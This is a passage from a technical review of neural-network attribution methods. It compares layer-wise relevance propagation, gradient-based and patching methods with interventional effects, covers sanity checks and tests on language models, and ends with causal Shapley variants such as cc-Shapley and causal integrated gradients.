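The network's last two units cancel for every input, so it computes ReLU(x₁). At (1, 1), the z⁺ rule still assigns half the relevance to x₂, through the unit with the positive sign.

Any intervention on the inputs has the same result in ReLU(x₁) and in this padded version, so a score that depended only on those results would be the same in both. Since the z⁺ score differs, no formula that uses only input-output effects can reproduce it, whether the formula uses single effects, averages or Shapley values.

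Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the property that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. The average causal effect (ACE) has this property because it depends only on the network's outputs. In ReLU networks, LRP's rule 0 also has it, except possibly at inputs where a gate is exactly at its switching point. Rule 0 equals gradient times input in these networks, and two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. Rule 0 therefore gives x₂ a score of 0 in all three networks above. In networks with other activation functions, it can depend on the implementation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' claim that LRP lacks implementation invariance is therefore too broad. They argue that LRP lacks it because it replaces derivatives with discrete differences, which do not obey the chain rule.

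### Relevance as a description of the route

A defender of LRP can reply that its scores describe how a network computes its output, which input-output effects don't capture. Gibaru and Nyiri similarly distinguish how relevance propagation distributes the output from how the output would change under a perturbation. On this view, the scores for ReLU(x₁) and its padded version should differ, because only the padded version sends x₂ through hidden units.

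This reply is reasonable, but a claim about the route is also a claim about the network SCM, so interventions can test it. For example, we can cut the connection from x₂ to h₁, so that h₁ receives 0 instead of x₂ while h₂ still receives the actual value. The table compares the resulting fall in the output (negative if the output rises) with the relevance that each rule sends along the connection.

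| Network | Connection cut | Fall in output | Rule 0 | z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1) | x₁ → h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | x₂ → h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | x₂ → h₂ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | x₁ → h₁ | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| | x₂ → h₁ | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| | x₁ → h₂ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| | x₂ → h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 0 predicts six of the seven results. It fails for the connection from x₁ to h₂, because cutting that connection closes the gate of h₂. The unit can fall only from 1 to 0, so the output rises by 1 instead of 2. The two cuts therefore give 2 − 1 = 1, whereas rule 0 gives 2 − 2 = 0, and this difference accounts for all of the missing effect of x₁.

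The z⁺ rule predicts none of the results. It sends no relevance along the connections into h₂, although cutting any of them changes the output. In the first network, h₂ cancels x₂, so a description of the route that omits h₂ does not explain why the output is independent of x₂. The reply therefore justifies scores that vary with the implementation, but not the use of z⁺ to describe the route.

Adding up a feature's relevance across paths also discards information about what each path contributes. In the first network, rule 0 gives x₂ a total of 0, the same score it would give a feature with no connections. The separate values of 1 and −1 show that x₂ enters the computation twice and that its two contributions cancel.

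### Insensitivity to the class and the later layers

An image classifier's last layer combines the same hidden features into a different score for each class. An explanation of one class score should therefore change if someone replaces that layer's weights or asks about another class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on a network's weights by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

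Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the object remained visible in the heatmaps, but the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Ignoring the signs made these two methods look much less sensitive to the weights than they were.

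*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the tests to the LRP rules. On the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, z⁺ and several related methods gave nearly identical heatmaps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. In one example, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

Repeatedly multiplying non-negative shares causes this. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to the other. One layer down, the relevance is split (2/3, 1/3) if it all starts at the first unit and (1/3, 2/3) if it all starts at the second. The gap between the two cases shrinks to a third of its size with every layer, so after ten layers they differ by less than 0.002% of the relevance.

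Negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 2 and −1, which also sum to 1, the gap triples with every layer. That preserves the information about the starting point but also magnifies small differences. Similarly, Sixt and colleagues found that with large enough α and β, the αβ rule stopped converging but its heatmaps became noisy.

They measured the convergence directly by running the backward pass twice, each time replacing the relevance at a late layer with different random numbers, and comparing the directions of the results. Almost every method reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The exceptions were rule 0 and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. DeepLIFT also converged when they removed that interaction, which supports their explanation.

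Combining rules helps only partly. With rule 0 in the fully connected layers and αβ in the convolutional ones, VGG-16's heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because images in standard datasets usually show only one class of object. They also note that it may matter little for some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough to predict the diagnosis.

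### Replies to the sanity checks

Some replies concern the choice of task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise each. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The choice of images may therefore partly explain why a method fails on ordinary photographs.

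Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps gives noisy heatmaps an advantage. Two unrelated random maps get close to the best possible score, although neither explains anything. Gradients may therefore do well in the test partly because they are noisy.

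Binder and colleagues also argue that random weights at the top of a network preserve much of its behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. By their formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size, random weights give the less active group the larger contribution only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, some connections skip layers and carry signals past the random weights. After they randomised one of its layers, the class scores still correlated with the original ones. The LRP heatmaps also hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output was largely preserved.

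Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They object to ranking explanation methods by how much the heatmaps change, and point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did better than gradient methods in tests where the highest-scoring parts of images were blurred.

These arguments are convincing against using the test as a ranking, but they do not explain why z⁺ gives the same heatmap for two classes. That comparison uses a single trained network with no random weights. The activations are the same for both classes, but a pixel's effects on the two class scores can differ. For example, blurring a cat could lower the score for "cat" and raise the score for "dog", and one heatmap cannot match both sets of effects.

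In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a common explanation for the clear heatmaps and their insensitivity to random weights. A ReLU unit without a bias is active only when its weight vector has a positive dot product with its input. Guided backpropagation and z⁺ discard negative terms during the backward pass, which brings the result closer to the direction of the layer's activations. In a random network, the parts of the weights that point in directions other than the input's tend to cancel, leaving a copy of the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer and sufficiently many random units.

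One interpretation is that the heatmaps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, not a score for each input. But the theorem behind this interpretation also applies to a network that has learned nothing, so a heatmap's resemblance to the input is not evidence that the network uses what the heatmap shows.

### LRP, unit-level effects and ACE compared

The choice of baseline can change a relevance score even in a network with a single linear unit. Suppose the network outputs a temperature in Celsius. If its input is also in Celsius, rule 0 gives an input of 20 degrees a score of 20. If the input is in kelvins, the network subtracts 273, and rule 0 gives the input a score of 293 and the bias a score of −273. ACE's default baseline moves with the data, so such a shift leaves ACE unchanged, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out.

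LRP takes less computation than estimating causal effects. Arras and colleagues note that it needs about as many passes as a gradient method. Measuring the effect of removing each of 1,000 features takes 1,001 forward passes. For the same 1,000 features, estimating ACE at 20 values per feature takes 20,000 evaluations of the approximate formula, although the fitted polynomials can then be reused for every later input.

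| | LRP | Unit-level effect | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does a chosen rule divide this output among the features? | How would this output change if the feature had a stated other value? | How does setting the feature to a stated value change the expected output? |
| Baseline | Zero for rule 0; implicit in the root points for rules such as z⁺ | The replacement value | By default, an average over the feature's possible values |
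| Additivity | Scores and bias terms sum to the output if the rule conserves relevance | Not in general | Not in general |
| Interactions | Depends on the rule; rule 0 keeps the gates fixed | Each feature's effect includes the whole interaction | Averages over the values of the other features |
| Equal results for equal functions | Rule 0 in ReLU networks, away from switching points | Yes | Yes |
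| Result for x₁ in the two-unit network at (2, 1) | 0 under rule 0, 4/3 under z⁺ | 1 for removal | 0.25 for the four equally likely inputs |
| Cost for k features | One forward and one backward pass | k + 1 forward passes | About k × m evaluations for m values per feature |

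## How well do relevance scores predict the results of interventions?

LRP can closely predict the average effects of some interventions on language models. Its accuracy depends on the model, the propagation rule and the kind of intervention. Most published results are averages over many inputs, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the scores are for any single prediction.

### Relevance patching

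To measure a component's effect by activation patching, a researcher runs the network on an original input and on a second input, called the patch input. They then repeat the original run with component n set to its value from the patch run. If L is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two output scores, the component's effect is

c(n) = L(original run under do(n = n_patch)) − L(original run).

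Every component needs its own forward pass, which takes too long in a large model. In 2022 Neel Nanda proposed a faster approximation, attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of L in the original run:

(n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n.

A component's activation is usually a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with the LRP coefficient ρ, the factor that turns an activation into its relevance score. Their method, relevance patching, estimates the effect as

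(n_patch − n_original) · ρ.

Both approximations cover all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. In a ReLU network under rule 0, ρ is the gradient, so the two estimates are identical. In a transformer they differ because LRP treats some factors as constants, including the standard deviation in each normalization layer.

A simplified normalization layer shows when this helps. Suppose the layer divides a pair of numbers by the pair's length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. L is the first number in the result. For the activation (3, 4), the length is 5 and L is 0.6.

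| Patch activation | Actual effect | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| (0, 5) | −0.6 | −0.48 | −0.6 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two patches change the direction of the pair but not its length, so holding the length fixed gives the exact effect. The third patch only doubles the pair, and the layer cancels out the doubling. The gradient accounts for this cancellation, but relevance patching does not. The better method therefore depends on how the patch input differs from the original.

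### Tests on eight language models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on sentences such as "After Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Anna". In the patch prompt, the names swap roles, so the right answer is "Ben". L is the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

They used 100 such pairs of prompts and patched the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers) and the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

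| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
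| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the gradient-based estimates were almost unrelated to the measured effects. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails in the residual stream, and explained this by the stream's large activations and the normalization layers.

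For attention outputs, the gains were mostly small because the gradient already worked well in six of the eight models. In GPT-2 Small, the gradient worked slightly better than LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not hold the attention weights fixed in this experiment, and they suggest that better rules might improve the results for attention.

Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, has the weakest results. Its correlations of 0.549 to 0.622 mean that relevance patching accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the measured effects. One model is not enough to tell whether accuracy falls with size, but the high correlations in the smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

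A high correlation does not show that the predicted effects have the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The formulas also average over prompt pairs, which can hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose that patching a component lowers L by 2 on half the prompts and has no effect on the others, while relevance patching predicts a fall of 1 on every prompt. The average prediction is right, but every individual prediction is wrong. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report accuracy for individual prompts.

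### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests are an older way to check attribution scores. The researcher replaces the features one at a time with an uninformative value, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. Each step is an intervention in the network SCM that sets a group of features to chosen values.

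For the two-unit network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (2, 1), rule 0 ranks x₂ first and the z⁺ rule ranks x₁ first. Removing x₂ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₁ by only 1, so rule 0 does better on the deletion test even though it incorrectly gives x₁ a score of 0. Any scores that put x₂ above x₁ would do equally well, because the test depends only on their order.

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests on networks that recognise a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Cell2Sentence models are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. scGPT is a transformer that reads gene names with their activity levels.

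As Gibaru and Nyiri did with image patches, the researchers masked genes from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area indicates better relevance scores. Masking the least relevant genes first produces the same inputs as an insertion test in reverse order, so the area combines the deletion and insertion tests.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
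|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random ranking | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models, though integrated gradients came close on the first. The researchers also used this test to choose the LRP rules for each model, which could favour LRP, but that does not explain the result, since even the weaker version beat the other methods. Neither version was better on all three models, so a user can't know in advance which rules to choose.

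A second experiment compared the sizes of scores and effects more directly. The network predicted how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter perturbs one gene, and one input specified the perturbation. Removing that input lowered the correlation between predicted and observed responses from 0.506 to 0.035, so the network relied on it heavily. The input's relevance scores had an absolute rank correlation of 0.814 with the resulting changes in the output, but this figure doesn't show whether the two had the same direction.

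LRP did worse on the activity of individual genes. In data from a simulator with known regulatory links, the relevance of the perturbed gene's own activity identified its direct targets only slightly better than chance. It did not show whether a target's activity rose or fell. Masking the gene in the network did no better, so the problem may be what the network had learned rather than LRP.

### Choosing sets of components

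Researchers also use relevance scores to find a circuit, a small set of components that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. The relevance-patching study looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The components were features of sparse autoencoders. The researchers scored each feature, kept those above a threshold and set the others to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's performance survived:

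faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none).

L_none is the result with every component set to its average. The researchers used 300 sentences to select the circuits and 100 others to test them. They excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation because the early layers respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps. It did somewhat better than integrated gradients for circuits of ordinary neurons. About 100 features were enough to account for most of the performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

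LRP performed worse than another method in a broader comparison in *Matryoshka attribution*. The paper uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task, with tasks that include simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each attribution method, the test keeps the highest-ranked components unchanged and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second input. It repeats this with between 0.1% and 100% of the components kept, and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains.

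The paper's own method learns a ranking by training on almost the same task. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, partly overwrites the low-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. The learned ranking beat all the tested baselines (p < 0.05), including LRP with the AttnLRP rules and integrated gradients.

One of the outperformed baselines ranked each component by the measured effect of overwriting it alone, so a method that predicted these effects perfectly would also have been outperformed. For example, if two components can each perform the same function, overwriting either one alone changes nothing, but a circuit that leaves out both will fail. The comparison shows that LRP is not the best way to choose a set of components, which is a different task from predicting the effect of changing one.

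The benchmark's main score also rewards circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour, a flaw the paper acknowledges. A circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1 when it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On the official leaderboard, the learned method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, but a circuit that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every size would score about 1. The paper adds a second measure, based on how often the circuit still favours the right answer.

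In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used LRP to look for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for a particular language. They computed each neuron's relevance on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and selected neurons whose relevance had unusually extreme values in one language but not in the others. They then set those neurons to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero.

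| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected for English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number as for English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

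The Vietnamese neurons fit the prediction best. Removing them lowered accuracy most in Vietnamese, to about the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the English neurons cut the English and Vietnamese scores by about 24% each, so those neurons were not specific to English.

The method failed for Chinese, where intervening on the selected neurons lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 3. The Chinese neurons also scored lower than random ones on Le and Li's own measure of selectivity (0.078 against 0.153), although Le and Li write that their method consistently beats random selection. The Chinese neurons did beat random ones, by 0.458 to 0.142, when GPT-4o graded the model's written answers.

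The problem may lie in the selection step rather than in LRP. Le and Li rank neurons by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevance scores by the same number leaves its kurtosis unchanged, so the method can select neurons that have very little relevance. The experiment also doesn't test another attribution method with the same selection step, so it can't show how much LRP contributed.

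### Small changes in a chaotic system

Patching and deletion usually make large changes, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests whether LRP scores match the effects of small ones. The test uses a ReLU network trained to predict the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. It compares the network's LRP scores with derivatives of the system's known equations, which describe how a small change in each variable would affect the future state. The test does not involve intervening on the network.

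LRP scores and gradient times input were almost uncorrelated with sensitivity, whether the paper computed sensitivity from the network's gradient or from the equations. The signed correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. Between the lobes, where x and y are close to zero, a small change in either can determine which lobe the state moves to. Gradient times input gives x and y small scores there because it multiplies their large derivatives by values near zero, and LRP with the ε rule behaves similarly.

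The paper therefore builds a second reference, which multiplies each derivative from the equations by the variable's current value. Most LRP scores matched this reference well, except those from the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, even though the paper applied that rule in only one layer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for the ε and γ rules.

Since the references describe the real system, a mismatch could come from the network instead of the explanation method. The network's derivatives could be wrong even though its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance. For most methods, agreement with the matching reference was worst on the stable lobes, where forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. Changing an input slightly and rerunning the network would distinguish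 the network's errors from those of LRP.

### Inputs the network has never met

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square may create an input unlike anything in the training data. Holding a neuron at zero may likewise create activity inside the network unlike any that the training data produces. The output may then change because the input or activity is unusual, rather than because the missing information mattered. The measured effect is still correct in the network SCM, since the network does produce that output, but it may be weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs.

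The objection is especially serious in weather forecasting, where physical laws tie the variables together. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that changing one variable alone can produce an impossible state, and suggests changing physically linked variables as a group.

Some experiments try to subtract the general damage that any unusual intervention would cause. In Le and Li's experiment, setting random neurons to zero lowered the English score by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the neurons selected for English. The 3.3-point drop estimates the general damage only roughly, because the random neurons match the selected ones in number but not in how active they are, and silencing very active neurons disturbs the network more. The single-cell study subtracts one deletion curve from another for a similar purpose, since both orders mask the same number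 of genes at each step.

Another approach is to use more realistic replacements. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler) mentions methods that fill a gap with similar parts of an image or with content from a generative model. But these replacements can restore what the researcher meant to remove. If a cat's ear is removed, for example, a generative model may paint it back in. The classifier's output would then stay the same even if it had depended on the ear.

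Activation patching avoids arbitrary values because every patched activation comes from a real input, but the combination of activations can still be impossible. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. For the input (0, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5. Patching that value into the run on (2, 1) gives an output of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the network never produces a negative output for non-negative inputs. Patching also requires a suitable second input. The sentences about Anna and Ben provide one, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave open how to apply relevance patching to text without an obvious counterpart.

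Penzel and Denzler instead edit a meaningful property of the whole image in small steps. They give an image-editing model an instruction, such as to darken an animal's fur, and gradually increase how strongly the model follows it. They run the classifier on each edited image and average the absolute slope of its output over the steps. Absolute values matter because an effect can reverse. For example, turning brown hair grey might raise the age that a network predicts, while turning the hair fully white might lower the predicted age again, since some young people dye their hair white. To check that the changes are not just noise, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the resulting scores with the original score.

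One test of the method used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one.

The scores differed less clearly between the networks. For fur colour, they were 0.0099 for the unbiased network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones. The gap was wider when Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, with average scores of 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. Changing the background had a statistically significant effect on all three networks, even where the score was only 0.00006, so significance alone does not mean that a property matters much.

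People can inspect the edited images for unwanted changes, but they may miss subtle ones that affect the classifier. An edit also changes many pixels together, so its effect cannot confirm any single pixel's score, though it could test an LRP explanation as a whole. Multiplying each pixel's change by its rule-0 coefficient and adding the results gives a prediction of how the classifier's output will change, just as relevance patching does for activations. In a ReLU network, this prediction is exact until a ReLU switches on or off, and a gradual edit would show how soon after that it becomes inaccurate.

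## What changes when the input features cause one another?

The interventions so far changed one or more chosen inputs of a network and left the others alone. A programmer can always do this, but changing a feature in the world may change other features too. A model that joins the feature SCM to the network SCM can represent both kinds of change. The feature equations produce the inputs, and the network's layers compute the output from them.

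### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that x₁ causes x₂ in the world, and that x₂ is always half of x₁. For the two-unit network, the joined model is

- x₁ = U₁
- x₂ = x₁/2
- y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If U₁ is 2, the input is (2, 1) and the output is 2. Setting x₁ to 0 in the causal model also sets x₂ to 0, and the output falls to 0, so the total effect of removing x₁ is 2. Overwriting x₁ only at the network's input leaves x₂ at 1, and the output falls to 1, so the direct effect is 1. LRP's rule 0 gives x₁ a score of 0 because it holds both x₂ and the gates fixed.

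For the indirect effect, x₁ stays at 2 while x₂ takes the value it would have had after the change, which is 0. The output at (2, 0) is 0, so the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, which is more than the total, because either change alone removes the shared term min(x₁, x₂).

Making the two changes one after the other splits the total effect exactly, but the split depends on the order.

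| Order of changes | Fall when x₁ changes | Fall when x₂ changes |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first | 0 | 2 |

The direct effect is half of the total effect if x₁ changes first and zero if x₂ changes first. The earlier calculation for this link gave different values because it started from (0, 0) instead of (2, 1).

### Which effect should an explanation report?

Researchers disagree about whether a feature should get credit for its effects through other features. The dispute is mostly about Shapley values, which require a number v(S) for every set S of features. This number is the expected output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent. There are three ways to fill in the absent features.

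- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent features follow their distribution among cases that share the values in S.
- Unconditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The absent features R follow their overall distribution in the data.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The absent features respond to an intervention in the feature SCM.

Some papers also write the unconditional version with a do-operator, which can be misleading. In those papers, the operator denotes an intervention on some of the network's inputs that leaves the others unchanged.

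Suppose that x₁ is 0 or 2 with equal probability and x₂ is half of it, so the only inputs in the data are (0, 0) and (2, 1). For the input (2, 1), the three versions give:

| | Conditional | Unconditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with no features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₁ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| v with x₂ = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| v with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
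| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All three pairs of scores add up to 1, the difference between the output and its average.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the unconditional version because overwriting one of a network's inputs leaves the others unchanged, and because the conditional version can credit a feature that the network ignores.

Janzing and colleagues were criticizing SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values, which was designed to use the unconditional expectation as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. They argue that the unconditional expectation is itself the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on it are flawed. A more recent attempt is *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a new value function designed partly to approximate the conditional expectation more closely, without creating impossible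 combinations of features.

The earlier caution about unfamiliar inputs applies to the unconditional version. Its value for x₁ = 2 averages the outputs at (2, 1) and (2, 0), although (2, 0) never occurs.

Heskes and colleagues argue for the causal version in *Causal Shapley Values*. It includes a feature's influence through other features and can separate this from the feature's direct influence. In the example, x₁ receives 0.75. If x₁ joins first, it causes x₂ to become 1 as well, and the expected output rises from 1 to 2. Had x₂ kept varying as before, the expected output would have stayed at 1, so this rise is entirely indirect. If x₁ joins second, x₂ is already fixed and the rise from 1.5 to 2 is direct. Averaging over the two orders gives an indirect part of 0.5 and a direct part of 0.25. The direct part here equals the unconditional score.

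These versions are suited to different questions. Suppose a lender's network reads income but ignores where an applicant lives, in a country where residence affects income. An auditor checking whether the network uses residence needs the unconditional score, which is zero. An applicant wondering whether living elsewhere would have changed the prediction needs the causal score, which is nonzero. The conditional score measures how much learning a feature's value changes someone's expectation of the output, and it would be the same if income determined residence instead.

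### Colliders and suppressors

Even a correct causal Shapley value measures only a feature's contribution to the network's prediction. Someone using a predictor to learn about diabetes wants to know how the features relate to the disease itself, which raises a further problem.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. The glucose reading is

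G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. The average of C is 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose. A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like G, is called a collider.

Once we know the value of a collider, each of its causes gives information about the others. With a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is over 90% if carbohydrate intake was 60, but about 2% if it was 100, because the breakfast explains the high reading. This association is called collider bias. Martin and Haufe call carbohydrate intake (C) a suppressor, a feature connected to the target through a collider. A model can use it to improve prediction by removing the part of the glucose reading unrelated to diabetes.

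For the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, the ordinary conditional Shapley values for predicting diabetes are about 0.17 for glucose and −0.30 for breakfast. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

cc-Shapley treats the feature under study differently from the features that serve as its context. It observes the feature but intervenes on the context:

I(Xⱼ, S) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

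Averaging these terms with the usual Shapley weights gives the cc-Shapley value. When the context is glucose, do(G) cuts the arrows into G from breakfast (C) and diabetes (Y). A high reading is then no longer evidence about either cause, so C is uninformative about Y and breakfast scores 0. Glucose keeps its score of 0.17, which still takes breakfast into account because do(C) leaves the arrow from C to G in place. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that a feature with no open path to the target in the causal graph scores zero in every context.

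The corrected scores no longer satisfy conservation. The patient's risk of 2% is 13 percentage points below the average of 15%, and the ordinary scores add up to −0.13. The cc-Shapley values add up to 0.17, so someone who read them as shares of the prediction would conclude that the risk is above average.

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to score each feature alone. This misses features that are informative only together, such as two binary features when the target depends on whether they differ. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent features that take the values 0 and 1, but each of those features is already informative by itself. Their example works only if the values are −1 and 1.

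The cc-Shapley method was tested in three settings, including two simulations. The first simulation used 3,000 random linear SCMs with eight features each to compare the regression coefficient of one feature alone with its coefficient in the context of a second. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, while intervening on it left the coefficient the same. The second simulation added body-mass index and average blood sugar to the diabetes example. Ordinary Shapley values associated a high body-mass index with a lower risk, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign.

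The third test used measurements of eight proteins, with one as the target. Ordinary Shapley values for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association that PKC has with the target when considered alone. This agrees with the theory, though no independent measure of importance was available to confirm it. The method requires the causal graph, assumes no hidden common causes, and fits two models for each feature and context.

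Martin and Haufe report that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative score, which they consider spurious. But the negative score describes the predictor correctly. The best possible predictor computes the log-odds of diabetes as roughly 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7, so entering a larger breakfast lowers its output. For an intake of 100, rule 0 gives breakfast a score of −16, equal to its contribution to the log-odds. That score is useful for debugging the predictor but is not a reliable guide to the causes of diabetes.

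### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley methods become slow when there are many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method, integrated gradients, to a known causal graph. Ordinary integrated gradients credits each feature with the effect of its own change along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x.

Causal integrated gradients visits the same points but assigns the credit differently. It writes every feature as

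xᵢ = cᵢ(parents of xᵢ) + hᵢ,

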